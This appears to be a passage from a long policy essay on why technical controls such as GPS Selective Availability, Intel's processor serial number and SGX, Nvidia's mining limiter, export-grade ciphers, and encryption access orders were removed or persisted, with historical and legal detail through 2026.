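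Clinton issued his own policy on 28 March. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) stated his intention to end the error within a decade, leaving the armed forces enough time to prepare. He ordered the Pentagon to develop ways to counter hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use. From 2000, the president would have to decide each year whether to continue the error, after receiving an assessment and a recommendation from the defence secretary.

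Sponsors of other controls could copy this yearly determination. It was weaker than a sunset clause because, under Clinton's order, the error would continue if a president failed to decide. But it forced the Pentagon to review the error before the first report to the president, due in October 2000. In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, asked the Joint Chiefs' staff to prepare a plan for ending the error. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies spent 14 months on the question. In February 2000 the joint staff advised that the Pentagon could set the error to zero.

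### The switch-off

The defence secretary, William Cohen, sent the recommendation to the White House on 26 April, and Clinton signed the order two days later. Shortly after midnight Washington time on 2 May, receivers from Antarctica to Norway recorded the error disappearing within a minute or two. Nobody had to replace or modify a receiver. Money described the change as essentially a software fix with a minuscule cost.

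The declassified order (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026) also barred the Pentagon from doing anything that would prevent it from reactivating the error. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, and science adviser, Neal Lane, had told him that removing the capability would be costly. They thought the capability might still be useful in the unlikely event of a sudden new threat. The order also kept anti-spoofing, which protects military users from false GPS signals. It did not affect the separate limits on speed and altitude that manufacturers build into civilian receivers.

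### Did the Pentagon have a substitute?

Officials said they could end the worldwide error because the Pentagon had learned to block GPS in a single region. The Pentagon had refused to agree to the switch-off until it had developed and tested such a technology, according to Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000). Money told reporters that officials had been waiting only for this, and that the final convincing test took place just before the joint staff reported in February 2000. The timing supports his account, since civilian demand had been growing for years while the successful test was new.

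Outsiders could not check this explanation because Money would not describe the method or how large an area it covered. He did suggest that blocking GPS in the Balkans would not affect users in Berlin or Athens. Jamming, which drowns out a signal with radio noise, is the most obvious method.

The declassified papers contain another reason, unrelated to regional blocking. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote that the expected enemy weapons using GPS for targeting had not appeared. They admitted that ending the error was "not risk-free", but reported that the agencies unanimously considered the risk acceptable. Cohen had concluded that the error had minimal military value, far outweighed by the economic and international benefits of a better civilian signal. If he was right, the error had already lost most of its military value, and regional blocking did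 not have to replace very much. Regional blocking was still probably the condition for the Pentagon's consent.

Regional blocking burdens civilians less than the deliberate error did in most places, but potentially more in a war zone. The error left everyone with a usable but imprecise signal, whereas people in a blocked area may have none. The government kept the ability to interfere with civilian GPS but stopped using it on the whole world every day.

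### Commercial demand and the European rival

Civilian users far outnumbered military ones by 2000. More than four million GPS receivers were probably in use, and the government expected the market to grow from $8 billion that year to $16 billion in 2003. In 1996 an American industry group had welcomed Clinton's promise because foreign customers could now invest with confidence, according to FlightGlobal. Lane knew of no opposition to the switch-off at home or abroad. Commercial demand explains why the government wanted to end the error, but not why it acted in the spring of 2000, when its plan allowed it to wait until 2006.

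The European Union's proposed satellite navigation system, Galileo, may have influenced the date. Three days before the press briefing, Berger and Lane told Clinton that acting now might influence the Europeans, who were deciding whether to develop Galileo, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." At the briefing, however, James Baker, who headed the government's ocean and weather agency, said that foreign systems were "not really a driver" of the decision.

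The hope of stopping Galileo was probably a secondary motive. The Pentagon's review, which began in 1998, focused on military questions, and Berger and Lane's memo put Cohen's assessment first. But Galileo could explain why the administration acted in April instead of waiting for the October report. Reporters suggested two other reasons for haste, an international radio conference that began the following week and the approaching end of Clinton's presidency. Money denied that the conference was a motive, though he said the decision would be welcome there. Asked about the end of the presidency, he replied that the only obstacle had been the need to be able to counter an enemy's use of GPS.

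Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, anyway. If the United States had stopped degrading the civilian signal only as a bargaining move, it would have had less reason to keep the signal undegraded after the move failed.

### Giving up the means to restore it

The September 11 attacks were an early test of the government's promise not to restore the error. On 17 September 2001, officials announced that they had not used the error since May 2000 and that their policy had not changed, according to *Selective Availability*. They reaffirmed the availability of civilian GPS in March 2003, as the war in Iraq began. Higgs would expect a government to take back such a power in a crisis, and the US government could have done so within hours.

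In the 2001 notice, however, officials reminded civilian users that GPS remained responsive to the "National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the defence secretary. On 18 September 2007 President George W. Bush accepted a Pentagon recommendation to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian signal, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007).

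In 2007 the Pentagon decided to stop buying GPS satellites that could degrade the civilian signal. It wanted to reassure civilian users and acknowledged that the change would not materially improve GPS performance, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007). Berger and Lane had warned in 2000 that removing the capability from the existing system would be costly, but in 2007 the Air Force was requesting bids for the new GPS III satellites, and the government could leave the capability out of them. The first GPS III launches were then due in 2013, according to Inside GNSS, and the decision did not remove the capability from older satellites.

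### Why this is the strongest government case

Selective Availability affected millions of civilian receivers worldwide, whereas the Clipper chip reached perhaps ten thousand telephones. The government could have kept Selective Availability. Clinton's deadline for ending it was still six years away, and a later president could have changed that deadline. No court had ruled against it, and no other government could switch it off. Unlike the call-records programme, it cost almost nothing to run, so ending it would have saved the Pentagon little.

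The agency that installed the control asked to switch it off and to give up the means of restoring it. In the call-records case, by contrast, the administration tried to keep the legal authority after the NSA had stopped using it.

The ratchet claim still holds in a weaker form. The error had been in continuous use for only about nine years, apart from brief exceptions, so officials had less time to come to depend on it than on a control that lasts for decades. The error also hurt the US government, which needed accurate civilian receivers in the Gulf and paid for correction stations at home. The armed forces gave it up only after they had another way to deny GPS to an enemy.

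The U.S. Code section *Global Positioning System* still requires the defence secretary to develop measures that make it unnecessary to use Selective Availability "continuously". That wording does not prohibit occasional use, but a satellite without the feature cannot degrade the signal this way.

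## Have chipmakers removed controls from their own processors?

Intel has twice dropped a feature from its new processors, much as the Pentagon left the deliberate error out of its GPS III satellites. The features were a serial number that software could read and a protected area of memory that the copy protection for 4K films relied on. Nvidia went further by removing a limit on cryptocurrency mining from graphics cards that people already owned.

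### The Pentium III serial number

On 20 January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, a PC processor due out at the end of February, would contain its own serial number. The number was 96 bits long, according to Intel's manual, *CPUID*. Any program running on the computer could read it with one machine instruction. Another instruction could block further reading until the processor reset, which usually meant restarting the computer.

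Intel wanted companies to use the serial number to keep track of their PCs, and online shops to check it alongside a customer's password. It also hoped that software companies would tie programs to particular machines to prevent copying. Intel told PC makers in March 1999 that a website could not read the number by itself and had to send the PC a program to do so (High, 2000, *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs*). The number itself restricted nothing, but it could be used to monitor people. For example, a website could link the different names someone used online from the same PC.

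The cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that the processor ID would provide any security. In *Intel's Processor ID* (Schneier, 1999), he compared it to an identity card that a shopkeeper may not inspect, so the shopkeeper has to accept whatever number the customer gives. A website would be in the same position, because a dishonest user could alter the software on the PC to return a false number. Schneier thought that criminals would evade the system while ordinary people lost privacy, which was also his view of the Clipper chip. He saw one good use for the number, a database of stolen processors, because thieves were hijacking trucks to steal the chips. Intel had said it would not use the number that way.

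### Off by default

Three privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Junkbusters and Privacy International, called a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". Intel gave way within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*. Under its original plan, owners could turn the number off, but it would come back on at every restart. Intel instead promised a program that would turn it off each time Windows started unless the owner chose otherwise. The company did not have to redesign the chip.

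The groups met Intel's executives on 28 January and decided that the program did not resolve their concerns, Tech Monitor reported. One objection was that websites could still refuse entry to anyone who kept the number off. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another privacy group, then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to halt shipments of the Pentium III. Other organisations added to the complaint, according to Computerworld's *Pentium III serial number protest gains*. Intel told PC makers that only the FTC could bring a formal complaint and had not done so.

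The protest was not large. High wrote that Intel was receiving a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, whereas it had received thousands a day in 1994 about a flaw in an earlier Pentium. He was briefing companies that Intel wanted to reassure, so he may have had reason to understate the number, but it suggests that the groups' access to the press and to Congress mattered more than how many people complained.

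The new default also protected owners less than it seemed to. Brian Gladman examined it for a British campaign group, with Intel's help, in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999). The owner could block the number in Intel's Windows program or in the BIOS, the software that starts a PC before Windows loads. Intel recommended that the number be off by default in the Windows program but on by default in the BIOS. Any program could therefore read the number during start-up, before Intel's program blocked it. On some PCs, the number also became readable again when the machine woke from sleep, until Intel's program, which checked every 15 seconds, blocked it again.

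Buyers also needed Intel's program, which Intel could not make every PC manufacturer install. Where manufacturers did not install it, Intel planned to supply it on a CD or as a download. The program turned the serial number off by default, but the vast majority of Pentium III systems came with the number enabled, according to a section of a PC maker's manual headed *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*

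### Why Intel left the number out of its next processor

Intel discontinued the processor serial number in 2000. Declan McCullagh broke the news in Wired on 27 April, in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette* (McCullagh, 2000). An unnamed Intel source told him that marketing, privacy and engineering staff had all opposed putting such features in Willamette, the code name for the Pentium 4, and that a management committee had agreed because the gains would not make up for the "bad rep".

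A week later Intel confirmed the decision but denied that privacy groups had caused it, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). A spokesman said that newer technologies, such as digital certificates and smartcards, suited the purpose better. When The Register pointed out that these had existed before the serial number, he conceded that there was "an element of negativity" around the feature. But Intel's support staff later told Hayim, a developer on its forum who could read only zeros for the serial number, that Intel had dropped it over "perceived privacy concerns".

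Intel's official denial is hard to believe in full, but the number had also failed as a product. Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The boycott may have contributed, because software companies had little reason to build on a number that many of their customers might have blocked. The privacy groups forced a change of default before the chip went on sale, which probably kept software companies from coming to depend on the number and so made it easier to drop a year later.

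Buyers also had more choice by then. When Intel announced the number, no competitor matched its fastest processors. *PC Processor Competition Consolidates* (Slater, 2000) describes AMD's Athlon, released in the second half of 1999, as the first serious challenger at the high end of the market. By the first week of January 2000, the two companies' fastest chips ran at the same speed. Intel did not mention AMD in any of its explanations, so competition is only a possible influence.

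The Pentium III was a mass-market product, unlike the Clipper chip. Slater put Intel's share of the world's PC processors in 1999 at 79 per cent and AMD's at 13.4 per cent. Late that year AMD was selling more than four million of its cheaper processors a quarter, and it sold about a million Athlons in all. If AMD sold the cheaper processors at that rate all year, the world market was about 127 million processors, of which Intel sold about 100 million. In 2000 Intel described the Pentium III family as the world's best-selling PC processor, so tens of millions of chips probably had a serial number, even though some Pentium III models lacked it.

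Those chips kept their serial numbers. Intel continued making desktop versions of the Pentium III until 2004, according to the blog post *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999*. Some of its later server processors also have a readable identifier.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In 2021 Nvidia, which has since developed location software for its AI chips, placed a limit on its graphics cards to make them less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. Miners of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, earned coins by repeating a calculation called a hash with different inputs until one result met a set target. Their expected earnings depended on their hash rate, the number of attempts per second. Graphics cards are good at this work, so miners bought cards that Nvidia had meant for gamers.

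The limiter, Lite Hash Rate (LHR), first appeared on the GeForce RTX 3060. The card's firmware and its driver, the software the computer uses to operate the card, detected the pattern of work typical of mining and slowed it down. The limit cut mining speed by about half, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*. Suppose a $600 card earns a miner $4 a day at full speed. Ignoring electricity, it earns back its price in 150 days, or in 300 days at half speed. Because of this slower return, miners would buy fewer cards at any given price, leaving more for gamers.

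Nvidia extended the limiter to every model in the RTX 30 series except the most expensive, the RTX 3090, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter*. Nvidia reissued several existing models with the limiter, so some owners had unrestricted versions of the same cards. The series was Nvidia's main line of gaming cards at the time, so millions of cards probably had the limiter.

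In September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, which chooses who adds the next set of transactions from among people who have deposited coins as security. A faster graphics card gives them no advantage. Developers of mining software had already weakened Nvidia's limit on mining speed by then.

A few weeks later, a Reddit user installed Nvidia's new Windows driver, version 522.25, and found that their RTX 3080 Ti mined at 112 million hashes a second, double its usual rate. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported this on 13 October and noted that the release notes did not mention the change. A new Linux driver had the same effect. PC Gamer found the same in its own test, according to Shaver's *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. Owners only had to download a free driver to switch the limiter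 off.

Nvidia's release notes did not explain why it lifted the limit, so others guessed. Digital Trends asked whether the company had acted because mining no longer mattered or because it had too many old cards to sell. TechPowerUp called the change a last-ditch effort to clear stock. But without Ethereum mining, an unrestricted card was not worth much more to a miner than a restricted one, so lifting the limit could not have sold many cards. Some buyers might still have been tempted, because a few smaller currencies, such as Ergo and Ethereum Classic, still used mining.

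The two explanations are compatible. During the shortage Nvidia could sell its cards to gamers, so it lost little by putting miners off. Once it had a surplus, it lost a sale whenever the limit put off a buyer. The end of Ethereum mining removed the reason for the limit just as the limit stopped hurting miners and started hurting Nvidia, the one company that could lift it.

### Intel's enclaves and 4K films

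Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, let a program set aside a private region of memory called an enclave. Software outside the enclave, including the operating system, cannot read its contents. SGX was a security feature with many possible uses, but makers of copy protection could use it against the computer's owner.

A PC has to hold the key to an encrypted film while playing it, the same difficulty Apple had with FairPlay. An enclave lets the player program use the key where the PC's owner cannot find it. The Blu-ray Disc Association therefore required SGX for playing Ultra HD (4K) discs on a PC, according to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022). The association also required encryption on the disc and on the connection to the screen.

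Intel left SGX out of its consumer processors from the eleventh generation of its Core line, which reached desktop PCs in 2021. Intel confirms on a support page that PCs with sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors can play 4K Blu-ray discs if the owner has enabled SGX, and that newer ones cannot. The news spread only in January 2022, after reporters noticed SGX in a list of discontinued technologies in Intel's data sheets. According to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*, the list for the twelfth generation was on page 51 of a 184-page document.

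Intel's support page gives no reason for dropping SGX. Hackaday noted that researchers had found numerous vulnerabilities in it since 2015, which would have made it more expensive to maintain and less valuable. Probably few PC owners used it to watch films, since that also required a suitable disc drive and player program. Five generations of Intel's main consumer processors included SGX, but far fewer people depended on it than owned those chips.

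CyberLink, whose PowerDVD program played the discs, could not replace SGX on its own. Its explanation, which appears in a discussion on Dell's customer forum, was that it was "no longer feasible" to support the discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. In the same discussion, customer RoccoP326 (2022) complained that copy protection hurt only people who bought their discs, and that PC makers should have warned buyers.

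After Intel discontinued SGX, the discs were still encrypted, but new PCs lacked the part that the rules required for decrypting them. The effect on buyers was like that of a music shop shutting down its authorisation server. The studios were also let down, because they had relied on SGX to let PC owners watch 4K films without giving them the key. If the rules had allowed player programs to carry on without SGX, Intel's decision would instead have made the discs playable without that protection. The outcome depended on the Blu-ray Disc Association's rules for PCs without SGX, which Intel had no need to consider.

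### What it would take to bring them back

| Change | Kind of removal | How to restore the feature on a device already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's program blocks the Pentium III serial number | Partial switch-off | Change the setting and restart |
| Nvidia's driver lifts the mining limit | Switch-off | Install a driver that contains the limit |
| Intel omits the serial number from the Pentium 4 | Discontinuation | Replace the processor |
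| Intel omits SGX from new Core processors | Discontinuation of a part; the discs stay locked | Replace the PC with one that has SGX |

A setting is the easiest of these to reverse. The owner of a Pentium III could turn the serial number back on in a minute, and in principle a virus could do the same by changing the setting and waiting for a restart. High acknowledged that any software could be vulnerable in this way.

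A driver gives the manufacturer more power, because one release can reach every card. In 2022, before Nvidia lifted the limit, its driver version 512.95 restored the limit on cards where it had stopped working, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA re-enables LHR on its graphics cards with new driver*. But miners could keep their existing driver, and Guru3D expected them to. Nvidia could lift the limit easily because owners wanted the update or did not mind it, whereas restoring it depended on miners installing a driver that would restrict them.

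Restoring a missing circuit takes a new chip design and then years for people to replace their computers. However, customers can't easily tell whether a circuit is missing. McCullagh's source said that Intel had left the serial number out of Willamette's design. Intel had been promoting the feature on its website only ten days earlier, so The Register suspected that the mechanism was already in the chip and that Intel would fill the number with zeros. In either case, a program requesting the number would have received nothing useful.

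## What was left behind, and did the controls come back?

The leftover parts of a control can do more harm than a serial number that reads as zeros. The United States relaxed its limits on exporting strong encryption in January 2000, but web software kept supporting the weak ciphers that the limits had required. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could make ordinary web connections use them.

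### Weak ciphers in web servers

When a browser opens a secure connection (one whose address begins with "https"), it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports. The server chooses one, and the two sides agree on a key for the session. Under the export rules, software sold abroad could protect this agreement only with keys of up to 512 bits. These keys were much longer than the 40 bits allowed for the cipher itself, but mathematical shortcuts let an attacker break them without trying every value. By 2015, anyone could break a 512-bit key within hours for as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of guides to web security.

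Some old browsers could use nothing stronger, so server operators left the export methods switched on for them. This seemed safe because modern browsers never requested those methods. On 3 March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA, a French computer-science institute, and his colleagues announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between the browser and the server, for instance on a public wireless network, changes the browser's request into one for an export-grade key, and the server supplies it. The browser should reject a key it did not request, but bugs made Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome accept it. The attacker can then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

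Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet daily to count the servers that still accepted such requests. Later that year, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues) described Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman exchange, another way of agreeing on a key.

| Group of HTTPS servers | Open to FREAK, 3 March 2015 | Open to FREAK, soon afterwards | Open to Logjam, March 2015 |
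|---|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | not given |

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* gives both 3.4 and 4.9 per cent for the share of trusted servers vulnerable to Logjam. The higher figure fits the counts better, because the most common weak setting alone accounted for 564,000 of the 14.3 million trusted servers (3.9 per cent).

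The share of trusted servers vulnerable to FREAK fell by more than four fifths soon after the announcement, but popular sites hardly improved. On 10 March the sites still accepting export keys included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal government's jobs service and the University of Michigan.

Logjam did not need a bug in the browser, because under the rules then in use the server's signature did not cover which method the server had chosen. A browser therefore could not tell that the weak reply answered a request it had never made. The attacker also had to do the hardest computation only once for each prime number that servers used in the exchange. After a week of computing on one prime, Adrian and colleagues could break a connection that used it in about a minute, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used the same prime.

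The developers of Apache, a widely used web server program, had added that prime to their software in 2005, five years after the government relaxed the rules, so the weak setting was still spreading when no law required it. David Adrian told Threatpost that his team was surprised at first because "we didn't think anyone supported export-grade crypto".

Arthur's account of lock-in fits these ciphers better than copy protection. A cipher works only if both sides support it, so an operator who switched off the old ones risked turning away visitors with old browsers. Keeping them seemed to do no harm. The government had no duty to remove what its rules had put into other people's software, and probably could not have.

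Adrian (2016), *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, puts most of the blame on the export rules. The protocol's designers drafted the relevant version while Daniel Bernstein was suing over the rules, and Adrian concluded that FREAK would not have existed if the government had already lifted the rules. The rules do explain the weak keys, but the attack also needed the browser bugs and fifteen years of neglect by operators. Bhargavan warned in slides that "obsolete crypto can bite you decades later". Adrian also pointed out that such bugs do less harm when operators have switched off the weak ciphers. In 2015 browser makers fixed the bugs and began to reject short keys.

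### Rented music and games that end

Copy protection now covers most paid music listening, even though Apple and the record labels dropped it from purchased songs in 2009. Apple still sells songs without it, but listeners moved to subscription services such as Spotify and Apple Music, which encrypt downloaded songs and stop playing them when the subscription ends. Spotify also requires subscribers to go online at least once every 30 days to keep their downloads, a much milder version of the daily check that Microsoft planned for the Xbox One.

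DRM suits the labels better in subscription services, because they license the same catalogue to several competing services and no longer depend on Apple's player. A listener who leaves one service loses playlists and downloads but has not paid for each song. Someone who subscribes for ten years and then stops still ends up with no music, but they knew they were renting it.

Buyers of some video games did not know how long the games would keep working. Ubisoft released The Crew, a racing game, in 2014, two years after saying it had dropped always-online checks on its PC games. The Crew needed Ubisoft's servers even for solo play, because the servers ran part of the game. When Ubisoft closed them on 31 March 2024, the game stopped working for everyone, including people who had it on disc. In September 2024 the company promised offline modes for the two later games in the series.

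Ross Scott, an American YouTuber, started a campaign called Stop Killing Games in response. Its main effort in Europe was a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it collects a million valid signatures. The petition asked for a law to keep games playable after publishers end support. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Gets Over 1 Million Petition Signatures Verified By EU* (2026) reported in January that the petition had passed the threshold, and TechSpot's *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures* puts the verified total at 1,294,188.

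The Commission refused on 16 June 2026, saying it could not propose such a duty at this stage because of publishers' copyright and other intellectual property rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces tension over videogame ‘end-of-life’ rules as players demand change*. Digitec's *The ‘Stop Killing Games’ initiative has failed in the EU* lists further reasons: publishers' freedom to run their businesses, their trade secrets, and the security risks of letting players run their own servers.

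The Commission offered talks between publishers and consumer groups, starting by the end of 2026, on a voluntary code of conduct. It also pointed to existing consumer law. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, said players should get appropriate reimbursement if a publisher closes a game earlier than the contract says or than players could reasonably expect. That could have helped someone who bought The Crew shortly before it closed, but probably not someone who had played it since 2014.

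Scott had expected the refusal. He complained that officials had met the industry's lobbyists much more often than the campaign's organisers, and that the proposals for the code missed the main issue. He is a party to the dispute, but the code as Digitec describes it deals mostly with when publishers should warn players, and a warning does not keep a game running.

The publishers' case is strongest for games already on sale. SimCity's offline mode took EA months, even with staff who knew the code. A publisher closing a ten-year-old game may lack both the staff to do that work and the expected sales to justify it. Studios could plan for the closure of new games at much lower cost. In May 2026 the California Assembly passed a bill with a similar aim, Assembly Bill 1921, by 43 votes to 16, and in June it was before the state senate.

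### Governments ask again for access

The demand that produced the Clipper chip has also returned. Marc Rotenberg, who campaigned against the chip, told Jarvis and Martin that the battle over key escrow "doesn't necessarily stay won". Jim Dempsey, another opponent, said politics has "very very few permanent victories".

After 2000 the NSA secretly pursued some of what it had failed to get openly. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described BULLRUN, an American and British programme to defeat common forms of encryption. Its methods included breaking ciphers with supercomputers, influencing technical standards and inserting weaknesses into commercial products. The best-known suspected case is a random number generator in a published standard. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The New York Times reported that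 the NSA had engineered a weakness in this generator. RSA, whose chief executive had lobbied against key escrow in the 1990s, made the generator the default in one of its software libraries.

Jarvis and Martin think it possible that the NSA put more money into covert access because it had lost the public argument. The timing fits, since a British intelligence document from 2010 described a decade of effort, which would have begun at about the time the export rules changed. But one round figure in a leaked document is weak evidence of a motive, and the NSA would have worked on breaking encryption anyway, because its job is to read other people's messages.

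The open demand returned most forcefully in Britain. In January 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. By default, Apple holds the keys to what customers store in iCloud, so it can hand over their photos and backups when the law requires. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keep the keys for most of this data on their devices, so Apple can no longer read it. Default iCloud storage therefore resembles key escrow with Apple as the key holder, and ADP lets customers opt out.

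The first order applied to iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. That account comes from a court document based on "assumed facts", which let judges discuss the order publicly without confirming it existed. The order did not allow bulk collection, and investigators would still have needed a warrant to obtain anyone's data.

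Apple withdrew ADP from Britain in February 2025 and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. Five members of the US Congress from both parties wrote to the tribunal arguing against secret proceedings, and President Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China". Britain withdrew the first order, but in September 2025 it issued another that covered only British users. American officials did not press it to retract this one, according to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*. Foreign opposition had narrowed the demand but not ended it. The campaign group Liberty (2026) announced on 4 August 2026 that Apple had filed a second complaint.

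On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. The judges inferred that officials had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice, so hostile states and criminals would learn very little from an admission (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

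Apple's main legal argument is that the 2016 law does not let ministers decide which security features a company may offer. It also argues that the government consulted it too little, discriminated against it and interfered disproportionately with human rights, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. A government spokesperson replied that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has used to help the police for years, and that such decisions belong to elected governments and independent judges. The claim that Apple would only be keeping an existing ability is accurate for customers on the default setting, but for those who chose ADP, Apple would have to regain keys it had deliberately given up.

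*UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the withdrawal of ADP to the order. People in Britain who had turned it on before February 2025 still have it. Alexander Cohen, who wrote the article that Schneier quotes, explained in a comment that only a customer's own devices can change the setting. Apple has said that these customers will eventually have to turn ADP off to keep their iCloud accounts, but in November it had set no deadline. Apple ended this protection for new users while existing users kept it, as Intel did with its serial number.

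### A returning control and a returning goal

A control returns when its sponsor restarts the same mechanism. The Pentagon did this in July 1991, when it restored the deliberate error in the GPS signal after the Gulf War, and Congress did something similar in June 2015, when it renewed Section 215 a day after it lapsed. A goal can also return through a different mechanism. In 2025 British officials wanted access to encrypted material under a warrant, as the FBI had in 1993, but they sent an order to one company instead of trying to sell a chip to the public.

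The mechanism affects who can resist a control. Customers defeated the Clipper chip by not buying it, but they cannot refuse a technical capability notice. Apple can resist one by going to court or withdrawing the product, and a foreign government can object on behalf of its own citizens. A new mechanism may also achieve less than the old one would have. Clipper was meant for telephone calls in general, whereas the British notice concerns one company's storage service, and many people now send encrypted messages that the companies carrying them cannot read.

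A similar control found after a removal is not always a substitute for the one removed. Subscription music services used DRM before the labels gave it up for purchased songs, so the 2009 agreement did not cause them to adopt it.

| Removed control | Position in late 2026 | Where the same goal is now pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip and key escrow | Not revived | Covert access, orders to companies |
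| Copy protection on purchased songs | Not revived on Apple's store | Subscription services |
| NSA's call-records programme | No new records reported | Other surveillance powers, purchased data |
| Section 215 for new cases | Still lapsed in April 2026 | Mainly national security letters |
| Deliberate GPS error | Not used since May 2000 | Blocking GPS in a region |
| Pentium III serial number | Never returned to Intel's PC processors in that form | Software and account checks |
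| Nvidia's mining limit | Not revived | Nowhere, since Ethereum mining has ended |

The publishers' retreat from always-online checks is harder to classify. SimCity still has its offline mode, and the Xbox One never got its daily check. But Ubisoft's 2012 promise covered only the check on whether a player had paid, so the company could keep the promise and still sell a game that stopped working when its servers closed.

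## What separates the controls that were removed from those that stayed?

The removed controls share several features, but a shared feature helps to explain removal only if similar controls that stayed did not have it. Five of the removals have a close counterpart that was still operating in November 2026. Comparing the pairs gives a rough test of six conditions that seem to favour removal:

- Whoever can end the control bears its cost, whether in money, sales, bargaining power or trouble for their own staff.
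- Buyers have an alternative, meaning a comparable product that they can lawfully get without the control.
- The control's purpose has gone, or something else now serves it.
- The control ends on a set date unless somebody renews it.
- Published evidence shows that the control achieves little.
- The control is cheap to switch off.

### The Clipper chip and CALEA

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) became law on 25 October 1994, while the administration was still promoting the Clipper chip. The FBI wanted both because new technology was making calls harder to tap. CALEA applies to the telephone network, while Clipper handled encryption inside the telephone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a carrier that receives a court order must be able to isolate the target's calls and the information about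 who called whom, and deliver both to the police without the target noticing. A carrier employee must take part in every interception. The carrier doesn't have to decrypt anything unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key, so Congress did not address the problem Clipper was meant to solve.

CALEA met much the same opposition as Clipper. FBI officials expected the industry to agree on a technical standard within a year, but by March 1997 the standard was 16 months late. Carriers complained that the FBI wanted costlier upgrades than the law required. Privacy groups objected to a feature that reported which mast a mobile phone was using at the start and end of each call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, adopted that feature anyway in 1999, along with six more capabilities the FBI had requested. The carriers' deadline slipped from October 1998 to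 June 2002.

Customers could decline to buy a Clipper telephone, but every American carrier had to comply with CALEA, and most customers never knew about it. Congress set aside $500 million to modify equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers pay for changes to anything newer, so keeping the law costs Congress almost nothing. Carriers also had less to gain from repeal once manufacturers had built the wiretap functions into their standard equipment.

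In 2004 a group of law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to extend CALEA to newer services, and in 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. The statute explicitly excluded internet service providers, but the FCC reasoned that these services were replacing the telephone services CALEA already covered. A federal appeals court agreed in June 2006. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2009) accused the FBI of using CALEA to expand wiretapping rather than preserve it as Congress intended, for instance by turning mobile phones into tracking devices.

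CALEA also survived a serious security failure. In 2024 the FBI reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into several American carriers. They spied on the communications of people in government and politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. It is unclear how much the wiretap functions helped them. Congress kept the law even though the breach harmed the government itself, through networks that it required carriers to make tappable.

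### Copy protection on songs and films

Film studios had the same reason to doubt copy protection as the record labels did. DVDs, which went on sale in the late 1990s, carried a lock called the Content Scramble System, and manufacturers had to sign a licence to get the keys for their players. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the discs. The studios sued a magazine that published it, and in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the magazine. Anyone could still find the program online.

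The film industry kept the broken lock on DVDs and put a stronger one on Blu-ray discs, which followed in 2006. If the keys from one model of Blu-ray player leak, the lock's administrators can prevent that model from unscrambling future discs. Streaming services also encrypt films, and some send their best picture quality only to devices that protect the keys in hardware. Pirated copies still appear online despite these controls.

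The labels undermined their own copy protection by selling unprotected CDs. Films had no equivalent of the CD, because the main digital format for home viewing was protected from the start. A studio that dropped copy protection today would be the first to offer a large, legal supply of unprotected films, whereas EMI only added to a supply that already existed.

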